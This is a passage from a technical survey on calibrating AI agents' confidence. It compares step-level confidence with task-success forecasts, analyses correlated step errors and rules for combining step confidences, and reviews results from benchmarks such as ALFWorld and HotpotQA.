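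Now suppose that step 1 succeeds if the coin lands heads and step 2 succeeds if the same flip lands tails. A confidence of 0.5 is still calibrated for each step, and the product is still 0.25, but the task can never succeed.

Both cases can arise in everyday tasks. An agent might guess which of two airports a customer means and use that guess to search for a flight and a hotel, so that both searches are right or both are wrong. Or a booking system might apply a single voucher at random to one of two tickets that each fit the budget only with the voucher, so that one ticket is always too expensive.

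The two agents state identical confidences, so no formula that uses only those confidences can be correct for both. A correct formula must also use information about how the steps are related.

### What correlation does to two steps

For two steps, the correlation between them is all that is missing. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that each step is right. Because the labels are 0 or 1, the product Y₁Y₂ is 1 only when both steps are right, so its average is the probability that both are right. The covariance of the labels is that average minus p₁p₂. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Rearranging gives

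Pr(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

With p₁ = p₂ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.855. In a thousand runs, the counts would be:

| Result | Independent steps | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps right | 810 | 855 |
| Only step 1 right | 90 | 45 |
| Only step 2 right | 90 | 45 |
| Both steps wrong | 10 | 55 |

Each step is correct in 900 runs in both columns. When errors are correlated, more of them fall in the same runs, so more runs have no errors.

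Step errors in agents are probably positively correlated most of the time, since one misread request can spoil several actions. For a given step accuracy, this correlation makes the product of step accuracies too low an estimate of the chance that every step is correct. People often describe the correlation as errors snowballing, which wrongly suggests that the product is too high.

In the software engineering runs in *Locating Hidden Failures*, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps after a wrong one. If only the previous step mattered, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong in the long run. Multiplying 95.2% over 20 steps gives a 37% chance that a 20-step run contains no wrong step, but accounting for the clustering of errors would raise that to 53%.

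Even when the correlation between steps is unknown, their accuracies limit the chance that all of them are right. That chance can't be higher than the accuracy of the least reliable step, or lower than one minus the sum of the error rates. For five steps at 0.99, it must lie between 0.95 and 0.99, so dependence between steps hardly matters. For 20 steps at 0.90, it can be anything from 0 to 0.90, and the product, 0.12, is only one of the possible values.

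With three or more steps, even knowing the correlation between every pair isn't enough to determine the probability that all of them succeed. Suppose two fair coins decide steps 1 and 2, and step 3 succeeds exactly when the first two have the same result. Every pair of steps is uncorrelated, and each step succeeds half the time, so the product is 1/8. But step 3 always succeeds when the first two do, so the true probability is 1/4. If step 3 instead succeeded exactly when the first two had different results, every pair would still be uncorrelated, but the task would always fail.

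### The probabilities that do multiply

Let q_k be the probability that step k is right *given that every earlier step was right*. The probability that all T steps are right is then exactly q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T, however the steps depend on each other. In the table above, step 1 is right in 900 of the correlated runs and step 2 is right in 855 of those, so q₂ = 855/900 = 0.95, and the probability that both steps are right is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

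An agent's step confidence usually estimates how often the step is right in runs that look like this one, rather than how often it is right when all earlier steps are correct. Some of those runs may contain an earlier error that nobody has noticed. A developer could ask the agent to assume that everything so far is correct, but the agent would have to make that assumption while reading a history that may contain errors.

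Logged runs with step labels can supply the conditional probabilities, but the number of usable runs shrinks with each step. If clean runs stay clean with probability 0.9 at each step, only about 135 of 1,000 runs are still clean when they reach step 20, and only those can be used to estimate q₂₀. Lin and colleagues suggest that when enough labelled runs are available, it may be better to fit a forecast of the task's outcome directly.

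Multiplying the ordinary step accuracies gives an estimate of the probability that every step is correct. The error in this estimate is at most the sum, over all steps after the first, of the absolute difference between a step's accuracy in runs with no earlier error and its accuracy in all runs. In the two-step example, this limit is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, and the actual error is 0.045.

Each difference depends on how strongly the step's correctness correlates with a clean record so far, and on R, the share of runs that are still clean. The difference is proportional to √((1 − R)/R), which is 1/3 when 90% of runs are clean, 1 when half are, and 3 when only 10% are. A correlation that has little effect at step 3 can therefore have a large effect at step 30, when fewer runs are still clean.

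The same growth eventually pushes the limit above 1, where it is useless because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. In Lin and colleagues' example of 20 steps with q = 0.9, this happens at a constant correlation of about 0.13.

Multiplying step confidences still works when steps are dependent, provided the confidences already reflect that dependence. Suppose half of all two-step tasks are easy, with both steps certain to be right, and half are hard, with each step having an independent 50% chance of being right. Each step is then right 75% of the time overall. An agent that states 0.75 for every step gets a product of 0.56, but 62.5% of tasks succeed. If the agent instead recognises the hard tasks and states 0.5 for their steps and 1.0 for the others, its products are 0.25 and 1, which match the success rates of hard and easy tasks. The product is wrong when steps share a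 cause of error that the confidences don't reflect, as in the coin example.

### Small overconfidence over many steps

Multiplying stated confidences can also give the wrong answer because the confidences themselves are wrong. Suppose an agent states 0.95 at each of 20 steps but is right only 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. The product is 0.36, but the true chance that every step is right is 0.90²⁰, or 0.12. With an ECE of 0.05, this agent would look well calibrated on its steps, yet its implied task forecast is about three times the true chance.

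Even a careful measurement of step accuracy leaves predicted task success uncertain. An estimate of 0.90 from 1,000 independent labelled steps has a margin of error of about 0.02. Multiplying step accuracy across a 20-step task then gives a predicted success rate anywhere from roughly 0.08 to 0.18.

Overconfidence and dependence are easy to confuse, because either can make a product differ from the observed success rate. Lin and colleagues separate them by inserting the product of the true step accuracies between the two:

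stated product − success rate = (stated product − accuracy product) − (success rate − accuracy product).

The first bracket measures the effect of misstated confidence, and the second measures the effect of dependence. Suppose the errors in the 20-step example cluster, so that 20% of runs are error-free instead of 12%. The stated product, 0.36, is then 0.16 too high, because overconfidence adds 0.24 and dependence subtracts 0.08. Positive correlation counteracts overconfidence, so a product that is far too high is a reason to check the confidences before looking for cascading errors.

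The product of step confidences can be miscalibrated even when each step's confidence is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues can bound the error in the product's average, but they list guaranteeing its calibration as an open problem.

### An experiment with chained questions

Lin and colleagues measured both effects in an experiment where the every-step assumption holds by design. They joined four unrelated questions from GSM8K or TriviaQA into a chain and counted the chain as a success only if all four answers were right. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, answered 150 chains in each of four conditions, which paired each dataset with either one conversation for the whole chain or a separate conversation for each question.

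| Condition | Step accuracy | Step ECE | Chain success | ECE of the product | ECE of a learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, one conversation | 78.2% | 0.175 | 42.0% | 0.420 | 0.145 |
| GSM8K, separate | 79.2% | 0.184 | 38.0% | 0.528 | 0.039 |
| TriviaQA, one conversation | 74.0% | 0.159 | 29.3% | 0.361 | 0.132 |
| TriviaQA, separate | 73.0% | 0.203 | 28.7% | 0.466 | 0.175 |

The model's average stated confidence ranged from 0.90 to 0.98, well above its accuracy. Multiplying these confidences raised the expected calibration error from 0.16–0.20 for steps to 0.36–0.53 for chains. Multiplying the measured step accuracies predicts chain success much better. For example, a step accuracy of 0.740 predicts that 30.0% of four-step chains will succeed (0.740⁴ = 0.300), and 29.3% did. In the other three conditions, the prediction is within about 0.05 of the actual success rate.

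The correlation between step errors was clearly above zero only for the GSM8K chains in a single conversation, where it was 0.089. In those chains, the product of the stated confidences averaged 0.840, the product of the step accuracies was 0.372, and 42.0% of chains succeeded. Overconfidence therefore added 0.468 to the overestimate of chain success. The dependence term, which is the success rate minus the product of the accuracies, was 0.048, about a tenth as large, and reduced the overestimate to 0.420.

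The learned rule in the last column gives further evidence that overconfidence was the main problem. It is a logistic regression that predicts chain success from the mean, minimum, maximum and product of the four confidences, along with the number of steps. It has no information about how errors in one step relate to errors in another, yet it removed most of the miscalibration. Its low ECE doesn't show that it could tell chains that would succeed from chains that would fail.

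The experiment can't show much about the strength of dependence in real agents. Its questions were unrelated, no answer fed into the next question, and there were no tools. The one positive correlation is also weak evidence, because its 95% interval runs from 0.023 to 0.159 and the researchers tested four conditions without correcting for multiple tests. In ALFWorld, where each action builds on earlier ones, they found a larger gap between the product of step accuracies and observed reliability.

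### A check against real conversations

CoQA, where later questions depend on earlier ones, provides a rough check on multiplying step accuracies. Mavi and colleagues' model got 81.2% of individual answers right, and conversations averaged 13.5 questions. If errors were independent and every conversation had the average length, the model would have answered every question correctly in about 6% of conversations (0.812^13.5), but it did so in 16.1%.

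Mavi and colleagues attribute the low share of flawless conversations to errors that propagate from one answer to the next. Propagation can reduce that share by lowering the accuracy of individual answers. But given that 81.2% of answers were right, clustered errors leave more conversations flawless than independent errors would, and the observed 16.1% is well above the 6% expected under independence.

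Besides bunching, differences in conversation length could explain part of the gap. Short conversations are much more likely to be flawless, and they raise the average by more than long ones lower it. If half the conversations had 7 questions and half had 20, the average length would still be 13.5. With independent errors, 23% of the short ones and 1.6% of the long ones would be flawless, or about 12% overall. With lengths of 10 and 17, about 8% overall would be flawless. Length could therefore explain a little of the gap or more than half of it, depending on how much it varies. To separate the effect of length from that of dependence, researchers would need to calculate the flawless rate expected with independent errors for each length and then average the results.

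### Minimum, mean and last step

Multiplication is only one way to combine step confidences. Other common rules take the minimum, the mean or the confidence at the last step. The table applies each to three imaginary runs, the last of which has one doubtful step in the middle:

| Rule | 20 steps at 0.95 | 40 steps at 0.95 | 19 steps at 0.95, one at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
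| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The minimum step confidence can be justified as the highest possible probability that all the steps are right, which applies when the steps depend on each other as strongly as possible. The product gives that probability when the steps are independent. Zhang and colleagues call the minimum a conservative substitute for the product, but it can never be lower than the product, so it is the more optimistic forecast of success. The mean step confidence isn't the probability of any particular event, and in a long run one disastrous step may barely lower it.

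Zhang and colleagues compared these three rules on 140 tasks each in ALFWorld and WebShop, scoring the combined confidence against task success. They tested seven kinds of agent. The table shows a standard agent and the researchers' full method, which keeps earlier confidences and doubts in the agent's memory and makes it reconsider low-confidence actions:

| Environment and agent | AUROC: last | AUROC: mean | AUROC: minimum | ECE: last | ECE: mean | ECE: minimum |
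|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, standard | 0.913 | 0.783 | 0.667 | 0.306 | 0.286 | 0.255 |
| ALFWorld, full method | 0.968 | 0.905 | 0.791 | 0.174 | 0.162 | 0.093 |
| WebShop, standard | 0.863 | 0.758 | 0.608 | 0.335 | 0.342 | 0.329 |
| WebShop, full method | 0.888 | 0.782 | 0.755 | 0.188 | 0.215 | 0.210 |

Ranking runs by their last confidence worked best in all 14 combinations of agent and environment, and ranking them by their minimum confidence worked worst. Yet the minimum had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in nine of the 14.

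The last confidence probably ranks well because the agent has seen the results of nearly all its actions by then, but it comes too late to prevent a failure. The minimum's low ECE may be partly due to its being the lowest of the three numbers, since lowering an overconfident agent's forecasts tends to improve calibration. The minimum may rank poorly because it stays low after one doubtful step, even if the agent has since resolved the doubt.

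### Doubts that the agent resolves

The mean also counts doubts that later information resolves. Suppose the airline's agent starts a search with low confidence because it doesn't know which airport the customer means, and the customer then names the airport. The early doubt no longer helps predict whether the task will succeed, but it still lowers the mean. Oh and colleagues argue that this is a general weakness of existing rules, which carry uncertainty forward but don't reduce it when the agent obtains new information.

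Their pilot on τ²-bench is consistent with this. Stated confidence averaged over each run was a weak predictor of success, as were averages of two measures based on word probabilities, which had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.66. On telecom tasks, average uncertainty sometimes fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones. The pilot doesn't show how much of the weakness comes from averaging, because the signals themselves may have been poor.

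Oh and colleagues propose a rule in which an action's effect on uncertainty depends on its type. A well-grounded question to the user or a database lookup would reduce uncertainty in proportion to the information gained, while other actions would increase it. Measuring that information gain is difficult.

### Focusing on the worst steps

A rule can also use the few worst steps rather than only one. In *TRACER*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give each step a risk score, then combine the average score of the riskiest steps with the highest score. They reason that conversations between agents and customers usually fail because of a few critical episodes, whose effect would be diluted by averaging over the whole run.

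The risk at each step is the largest of four signals: how little probability the model assigned to its own content words, how much the agent repeats itself, how poorly a tool's result matches the request, and how poorly the customer's reply matches the agent's message. On τ²-bench, AUROC for predicting failure was between 0.67 and 0.81 and higher than every baseline in all nine combinations of three models and three domains.

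The baselines also used different signals, so this isn't a clean test of the combining rule. Tayebati and colleagues did compare taking the maximum with adding and multiplying. The maximum did best in all nine cases, beating multiplication by 0.01 to 0.21. However, they appear to have compared ways to combine the four signals within a step, so the result provides little evidence about multiplying confidences across steps.

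### How well the product forecasts real tasks

Lin and colleagues tested multiplication on real runs. At every step, they multiplied the agent's step confidences so far and scored the product against the final outcome. They compared this with the agent's stated forecast of success and with a simple model whose only input was the number of steps taken.

| Run | AUROC: product | AUROC: stated forecast | AUROC: step count | ECE: product | ECE: stated forecast | ECE: step count |
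|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.630 | 0.591 | 0.562 | 0.084 | 0.125 | 0.046 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.732 | 0.533 | 0.755 | 0.193 | 0.209 | 0.021 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.662 | 0.293 | 0.768 | 0.093 | 0.650 | 0.009 |

The product did better than the agent's own forecast on both measures in all three cases, even though the assumption behind it is false for these tasks. In ALFWorld, this may be because the product falls with every step whose confidence is below 1, so it tends to be lower for long runs, which usually fail there. Counting the steps gave slightly better ranking than the product with the Qwen model, clearly better ranking with Llama, and far better calibration with both.

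HotpotQA runs were short, and two thirds took exactly three steps, so the step count carried little information. The product of the step confidences ranked these runs better than the step count did, which suggests that the confidences had some value.

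## Where the two scores disagree on the same runs

In the ALFWorld runs, the product of an agent's step confidences ranked runs by success better than the agent's own forecast of success did, even though the step confidences were meant to judge steps rather than the task. Scoring confidence against both targets on the same runs can produce disagreements like this one about which method is better. The same signal can also be too low for one target and too high for the other, or rank cases well for one and badly for the other.

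### Six runs and two monitors

An airline's agent attempts six flight changes. Monitor A reports its confidence that the agent searched for flights correctly, and Monitor B reports its confidence that the task will succeed.

| Run | What happened | Search correct | Task succeeded | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right day, but the last seat sells out | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
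| 2 | Right day, and the agent books the flight | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Right day, but the agent books without asking | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 4 | Wrong day, and the customer gives up | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 5 | Wrong day, but the agent notices and searches again | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 6 | Wrong day, and the agent books it | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Monitor A scores every correct search above every wrong one, so its AUROC for the search is 1. Its AUROC for the task is 0.5. The two successes and four failures form eight pairs, and Monitor A orders four of them correctly, ranking run 2 above runs 3, 4 and 6, and run 5 above run 6. Monitor B scores 1 for the task and 0.5 for the search, so which monitor is better depends on the target.

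Whether Monitor A is overconfident also depends on the target. Its mean confidence is 0.40, while half the searches were correct and a third of the tasks succeeded, so it is underconfident by 0.10 about the search and overconfident by 0.07 about the task. Recalibrating Monitor A against the outcomes would correct its mean confidence but not its ranking of the runs.

### Flawed reasoning and wrong answers

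Mavi and colleagues compared several ways of scoring their model's solutions to GSM8K math problems. Some methods gave the whole solution one confidence score, while others scored each step and used the lowest score for the whole solution. The researchers tested both kinds against labels for whether the reasoning steps were correct and labels for whether the final answer was correct.

The best step scorer was an 11-billion-parameter Llama model trained to spot wrong steps. In its training data, each step followed a corrected version of the earlier steps, so the model learned to score a step as if everything before it was right. In testing, it was given the agent's own earlier steps, including the mistakes.

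| Scorer | Scores | AUROC, reasoning | AUROC, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama | each step | 0.907 | 0.872 |
| Trained Llama | whole solution | 0.843 | 0.869 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | each step | 0.670 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | whole solution | 0.880 | 0.895 |
| Llama, prompted only | each step | 0.676 | 0.669 |
| Llama, prompted only | whole solution | 0.586 | 0.590 |
| Classifier on activations | each step | 0.750 | 0.738 |
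| Classifier on activations | whole solution | 0.608 | 0.605 |
| Agent's stated confidence | each step | 0.546 | 0.559 |
| Agent's stated confidence | whole solution | 0.556 | 0.560 |

The trained step scorer was best at finding flawed reasoning, and GPT-4.1-mini, judging the whole solution, was best at finding wrong answers. Their leads of 0.027 and 0.023 AUROC are not large, since with 879 test solutions each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.01. The shift between targets is more convincing because it appears in most of the scorers. Four of the five step scorers in the table did worse at finding wrong answers than at finding flawed reasoning, while four of the five whole-solution scorers did better at finding wrong answers.

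The two sets of labels differ because 60 of the 879 solutions reached the right answer through at least one wrong step. In one problem, the agent assumed that Mico and Marco were 5 and 15, although the question didn't give their individual ages. The answer depended only on the sum of their ages, so the assumption didn't affect it.

An alarm on one of these 60 solutions counts as correct under the reasoning labels and as a false alarm under the answer labels. The trained step scorer flagged 36 of them, and the same model scoring whole solutions flagged 22. GPT-4.1-mini flagged 30 when it judged whole solutions but 18 when it judged steps. The agent's own stated confidence flagged three when it was given for whole solutions and none when it was given for each step.

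Which scorer does better on final answers also depends on the measure. The trained step scorer could catch 90% of the wrong answers while flagging 36.9% of the right ones. GPT-4.1-mini had a higher AUROC, but it could not catch more than 88% of the wrong answers without flagging every solution.

The count of 60 is hard to reconcile with the agent's step accuracy. If 65.6% of the 879 answers were right and 60 of the solutions behind those right answers contained an error, about 59% of all solutions had no wrong step. Yet the agent got only 47.6% of steps right. Both figures could hold if the flawed solutions were much longer than the others, or if the researchers measured accuracy on a different set of problems. If more than 60 solutions were right for the wrong reasons, the two targets differ more than they appear to in the table.

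On the CoQA conversations, every method did better when it scored each answer separately than when it scored the whole conversation. The trained Llama reached 0.952 with separate scores and 0.689 with a single score. A CoQA conversation counts as correct only if every answer is correct, so a correct outcome rules out any faulty step.

### Two confidences at every step

Mavi and colleagues mostly tested outside judges. In the ALFWorld study, Lin and colleagues asked the agent itself for two numbers at every step: its confidence in the current action and its estimated chance that the task would succeed.

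Qwen3.5-9B played 134 household games about four times each, with up to 50 steps per run, and succeeded in 51.4% of its 512 runs. Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 31.7% of 416 runs. It was also scheduled for 512, but 96 were lost because the expert planner took too long on some household state and the researchers had to abandon whole batches. The remaining runs may therefore lean towards states the planner could handle quickly.

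The planner supplied the step labels. In the main analysis, a step was correct if it was non-regressive, meaning that it did not increase the number of actions still needed. The table gives the signed gap for each confidence against its own target:

| Agent | Step confidence, steps 1–10 | Step confidence, steps 41–50 | Task forecast, steps 1–10 | Task forecast, steps 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
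| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.225 | −0.311 | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.107 | −0.133 | +0.301 | +0.832 |

Late in the runs, both agents were underconfident about their steps and overconfident about their tasks. Qwen's step confidence was too low at all 50 steps. Anyone who checked only one of the two numbers would therefore have been wrong about the other.

By step 41, the two targets are far apart. Most successful runs have ended, so nearly all the remaining runs will fail, yet almost any action in a run that is bound to fail is non-regressive. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes the same problem in robots. After an irreversible failure, a robot may still give its next action a high probability, although the probability of completing the task should be close to zero.

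Qwen's confidences were less extreme than either target. Its step accuracies imply that about 96% of its steps were non-regressive, so its late step confidence must have averaged about 0.65, when an accurate figure would have been about 0.96. Its late forecast must have averaged at least 0.42, when an accurate figure would have been close to zero.

Whether a confidence of 0.65 was too low depends on the label. An agent that wanders around a kitchen without getting closer to its goal has good reason to doubt its actions, but they are correct under the non-regressive label. Under the strict-progress label, the same confidence could easily be too high.

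### The label also changes the measured dependence

For Qwen, stricter labels made a step's correctness correlate more strongly with an error-free record before it. Lin and colleagues compared runs of the same game, which removes most of the correlation that arises simply because some games are harder. Without that control, the figure for Qwen's non-regressive label was 0.079 instead of 0.035. Llama's correlations were also much higher under the two stricter labels:

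| Step label | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Non-regressive | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| Valid action | 0.178 | 0.267 |
| Strict progress | 0.395 | 0.265 |

The non-regressive figure for Llama is not clearly different from zero. When 96% of steps are correct, too few are wrong to show much of a pattern. The label with the strongest dependence also differs between the two agents, so a study that reported only one label could reach a different conclusion about which agent's errors cluster more.

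Even a weak correlation matters over many steps. Among Qwen runs that reached step 20, 62.2% had no regressive step up to that point, while the product of the step accuracies was 49.0%. By step 50, the figures were 27.4% and 13.9%. Since nearly all runs that reached step 50 failed, more than a quarter of these failures contained no step labeled regressive.

### A step signal that beats the task forecast

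For both agents, the product of the step confidences ranked runs better than the direct forecast did. For Qwen, the product had an AUROC of 0.732, compared with 0.533 for the direct forecast. However, the step confidences were too low even as estimates of step correctness.

The product also had a better Brier score, 0.221 against 0.300 for Qwen and 0.109 against 0.595 for Llama. For Llama, however, a constant forecast of 0.11 would have scored slightly better than the product, at 0.098.

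A forecast that used only the number of steps taken had the best Brier score for both agents, 0.168 for Qwen and 0.089 for Llama. Run length is a confound because the easiest type of task averaged 16.3 steps and a 96.7% success rate, while the hardest averaged 46.1 steps and a 13.5% success rate. The product of the step confidences shrinks as steps accumulate, so its success as a forecast doesn't show that the individual confidences distinguished good actions from bad ones.

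The confidence the agents stated at their first errors suggests that they could not. Qwen was underconfident about its steps overall, but its mean step confidence at its first regressive step was 0.856, higher than its average of about 0.74 over the first ten steps. Llama's mean at its first regressive step was 0.844, about the same as its usual level.

These first errors came early, on average 35% of the way through a run for Qwen and 20% for Llama. Qwen later undid the damage in 60.2% of its runs with an error and Llama in 63.2%, but only 10.0% and 7.8% of all runs with an error succeeded. Since so few of these runs succeeded, a confidence of 0.85 at the error scores badly against both targets.

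Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to undoing the damage, which left too few steps to finish the task. That probably explains some of the failures, and others could have happened because the games were hard.

### The HotpotQA runs and a stronger model

Lin and colleagues also collected both confidences on 300 HotpotQA questions, where an agent could search or answer and had at most six steps. They had no planner to label the searches, so these results concern only the outcome.

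Qwen2.5-32B answered 65.7% of the questions correctly. Its forecasts were too low by 0.166 at the first step and too high by 0.320 at the sixth, although few runs lasted that long. Pooling all the steps gave an ECE of 0.125, which doesn't show the shift from underconfidence to overconfidence. Recalibrating the pooled forecasts lowered the ECE to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

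The researchers then gave the same questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro. It answered 71.7% correctly and took 2.7 steps on average, but its ECE was 0.248, twice that of the weaker model. It was overconfident at every step, by 0.245 early on and 0.608 late, though the late figure comes from only 13 forecasts.

With Gemini on HotpotQA, the runs were so short that the number of steps taken ranked them no better than chance (AUROC 0.495). Gemini's direct forecast and the product of its step confidences both ranked the runs better, but each had an ECE more than 0.2 higher than the step count's. With Llama in ALFWorld, the step count had been the best signal for both ranking and calibration. The best signal for ranking runs may therefore differ between tasks or models.

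### Do models distinguish the two questions?

An agent may give two confidence scores without distinguishing what each one measures. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested this on math problems with four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters. After each step, the model stated its confidence that the step was correct and its confidence that *every* step so far was correct.

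Theron kept the problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, then had Claude Opus 5.5 find the first error in each solution. In a check on 100 flawed solutions with human labels, Claude found the exact step in 85. The study contains 2,017 solutions with an error, and at the first error the two confidences were almost identical:

| Model | Confidence in the step | Confidence in all steps so far | Errors where the latter fell by 10 points or more |
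|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.3% | 95.1% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6% | 97.2% | 8.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.3% | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Phi-4 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

Both numbers should have been close to zero, because the step was wrong and the derivation was therefore no longer correct. Neither was much use for ranking. Among steps at the same position in a solution, both confidences had an AUROC of between 0.500 and 0.561 for spotting an error. The position of the step alone reached 0.69 to 0.74, because a solution stays wrong after its first error and later steps more often come after that error.

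This test is slightly unfair to step confidence because it counts every step after the first error as wrong, including valid calculations that start from a wrong number. Confidence in the whole derivation, which the test measures fairly, did no better.

Theron concludes that the models, when asked for their confidence in the derivation, repeated their confidence in the current step. If each step confidence assumes that the earlier steps are correct, confidence in the derivation should equal the product of the step confidences. Qwen's was 9.2 points higher than that product at the first error.

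For the other three models, the excess was only 0.6 to 1.7 points. This is weak evidence of repetition, because their confidences were so high that the two answers should barely differ. A model that is 99.9% sure of each of five steps should be 99.5% sure of all five. These models were badly overconfident, but their two answers were nearly consistent with each other. Most of the evidence that models confuse the two questions therefore comes from Qwen. The format may also have encouraged copying, since the model wrote the two percentages on consecutive lines.

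Theron's second question also differs from a task forecast because it covers only the steps already taken. A forecast must allow for later mistakes, repairs and lucky answers too. In 231 of the 2,017 flawed solutions, the model still reached the correct final answer.

Models can answer differently when asked whether the whole task will succeed rather than whether the current step is correct. In the ALFWorld runs, Llama's step confidence stayed at about 0.84 throughout, while its forecast of success averaged no more than 0.62 over the first ten steps and at least 0.83 over the last ten. The model was evidently not giving the same number for both questions, but its forecast moved in the wrong direction, rising as the runs still in progress became less likely to succeed.

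### Larger and newer models

Most of the agents that researchers have scored on both targets are small, and several date from 2024. Theron did not test very large models or models trained to reason at length, and Mavi and colleagues tested a small model on school problems.

Results from Qwen3.5-9B may generalize especially poorly to other models. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked several models to estimate, before starting, their chance of completing command-line tasks. Qwen3.5-9B was the most overconfident, overestimating its success rate by 38 and 41 percentage points on two benchmarks, while the much larger GLM-5.2 overestimated its own by 13 and 15 points. Some of the late overconfidence in ALFWorld could therefore be specific to Qwen3.5-9B.

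Overconfidence can shrink as a run continues, even in stronger models. Kaddour and colleagues had a second agent estimate the chance of success partway through each software repair. Between 25% and 75% of the way through, the signed gap between estimated and actual success rates fell from +0.32 to +0.12 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from +0.65 to +0.45 for Gemini 3 Pro, and from +0.31 to −0.10 for Claude Opus 4.5. These drops in confidence were mostly uninformative because they were similar in successful and failed runs.

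How ranking changes during a task also differs between model families. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), five OpenAI and five Claude models forecast their success after every tool call on software tasks. Four of the OpenAI models ranked tasks better as they went on, while the Claude models improved at first and then became worse than at the start. Reasoning models did no better than the others. Both studies scored confidence only against the outcome, so they can't show whether the same models' confidence in individual steps behaved differently.

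*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest comparison on recent models. Eight models each controlled a simulated person through 100 household tasks, in which the simulator sometimes made an action fail or knocked an object out of the person's hand. At each step, the model judged whether its last action had made progress, changed nothing or undone something. It also predicted which of the task's requirements it would eventually meet, and gave its confidence in each judgement.

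| Model | ECE, last action | ECE, final result | AUROC, last action | AUROC, final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
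| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

The two scores also disagree in current models. All eight models were better calibrated about their last action than about the final result, but for seven of them, confidence better separated right from wrong judgements when those judgements were about the final result.

These confidences differ slightly from both step confidences and task forecasts. A model that predicts failure with 90% confidence is right if the task fails, so high confidence doesn't mean it predicts success. The question about the last action covers what the action did, not whether it was a good choice.

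Yang and colleagues found that models' mistakes about steps carried over into their predictions about the task. Models often reported progress when nothing relevant had changed, for example after eating an eggplant when the task was to eat bread. When a model made such a false report and revised its prediction at the same time, the share of the task it expected to complete rose by an average of 30.6 percentage points, while the accuracy of its predictions fell by 27.3 points.

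The best signal can also depend on the target in recent mid-sized models. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) compared 14 signals computed from the word probabilities of Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B as the models operated simulated apps. They inserted advice after each step of a run, let the agent finish, and recorded whether the result improved. Signals that better detected failed runs tended to be no better, or worse, at identifying the steps where advice helped. The rank correlation between the two abilities was −0.12 for Gemma and −0.41 for Qwen.

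The model's confidence that its own action was right, measured as the probability of the word "True", was one of the weakest detectors of failure for Gemma. For Qwen it was worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.44. Yet it was the most consistent predictor of where advice would help, across both models and all four kinds of advice tested. The step-level target in this study was the benefit of a correction, not the correctness of the step. The two can differ because a wrong step may be beyond repair, and advice may still help at a correct one.

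## What step labels cost and what can replace them

Suppose an airline logs 200 runs of 30 steps each. Scoring the agent's task forecasts takes 200 outcome labels, while scoring its step confidences takes 6,000 step labels. The airline could replace those step labels with rollout values, but running eight fresh continuations from every step takes 48,000 partial runs. The average continuation is about 15 steps long, so the airline would have to generate roughly 700,000 steps to label the original 6,000.

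Scoring task forecasts takes only one label per run, because all 30 forecasts in a run share one result. The same 200 outcomes give a Brier score or an AUROC at step 1, step 10 or step 30, and a program can often determine them by checking the final booking. More forecasts per run don't add precision, though. With 200 outcomes, an observed success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points at any one step number.

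Few agent benchmarks have step labels. Oh and colleagues surveyed 44 and found only four that judged every turn. More checked intermediate milestones, but these were still only about a third as common as benchmarks that judged each run once, at the end. The researchers attribute the shortage of step labels to runs of more than a hundred steps, the price of having a leading model read them, and task rules that can take a person a couple of hours to understand.

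### What annotators' hours buy

Published annotation times are hard to compare because they cover different work. Sun and colleagues report roughly 800 human hours for the 1,019 runs in OSReward, or about 47 minutes per run. Three people judged each run independently, two senior reviewers settled disagreements, and reviewers checked the hardest cases again. They produced verdicts on whole runs, with quality ratings for successes and error categories for failures, but no step labels. Even outcome labels can therefore take many hours when no program can check the outcomes. *AgentHorizon* (2026) reports four hours of "annotation" per task, but that time went into designing tasks and recording people as they performed them.

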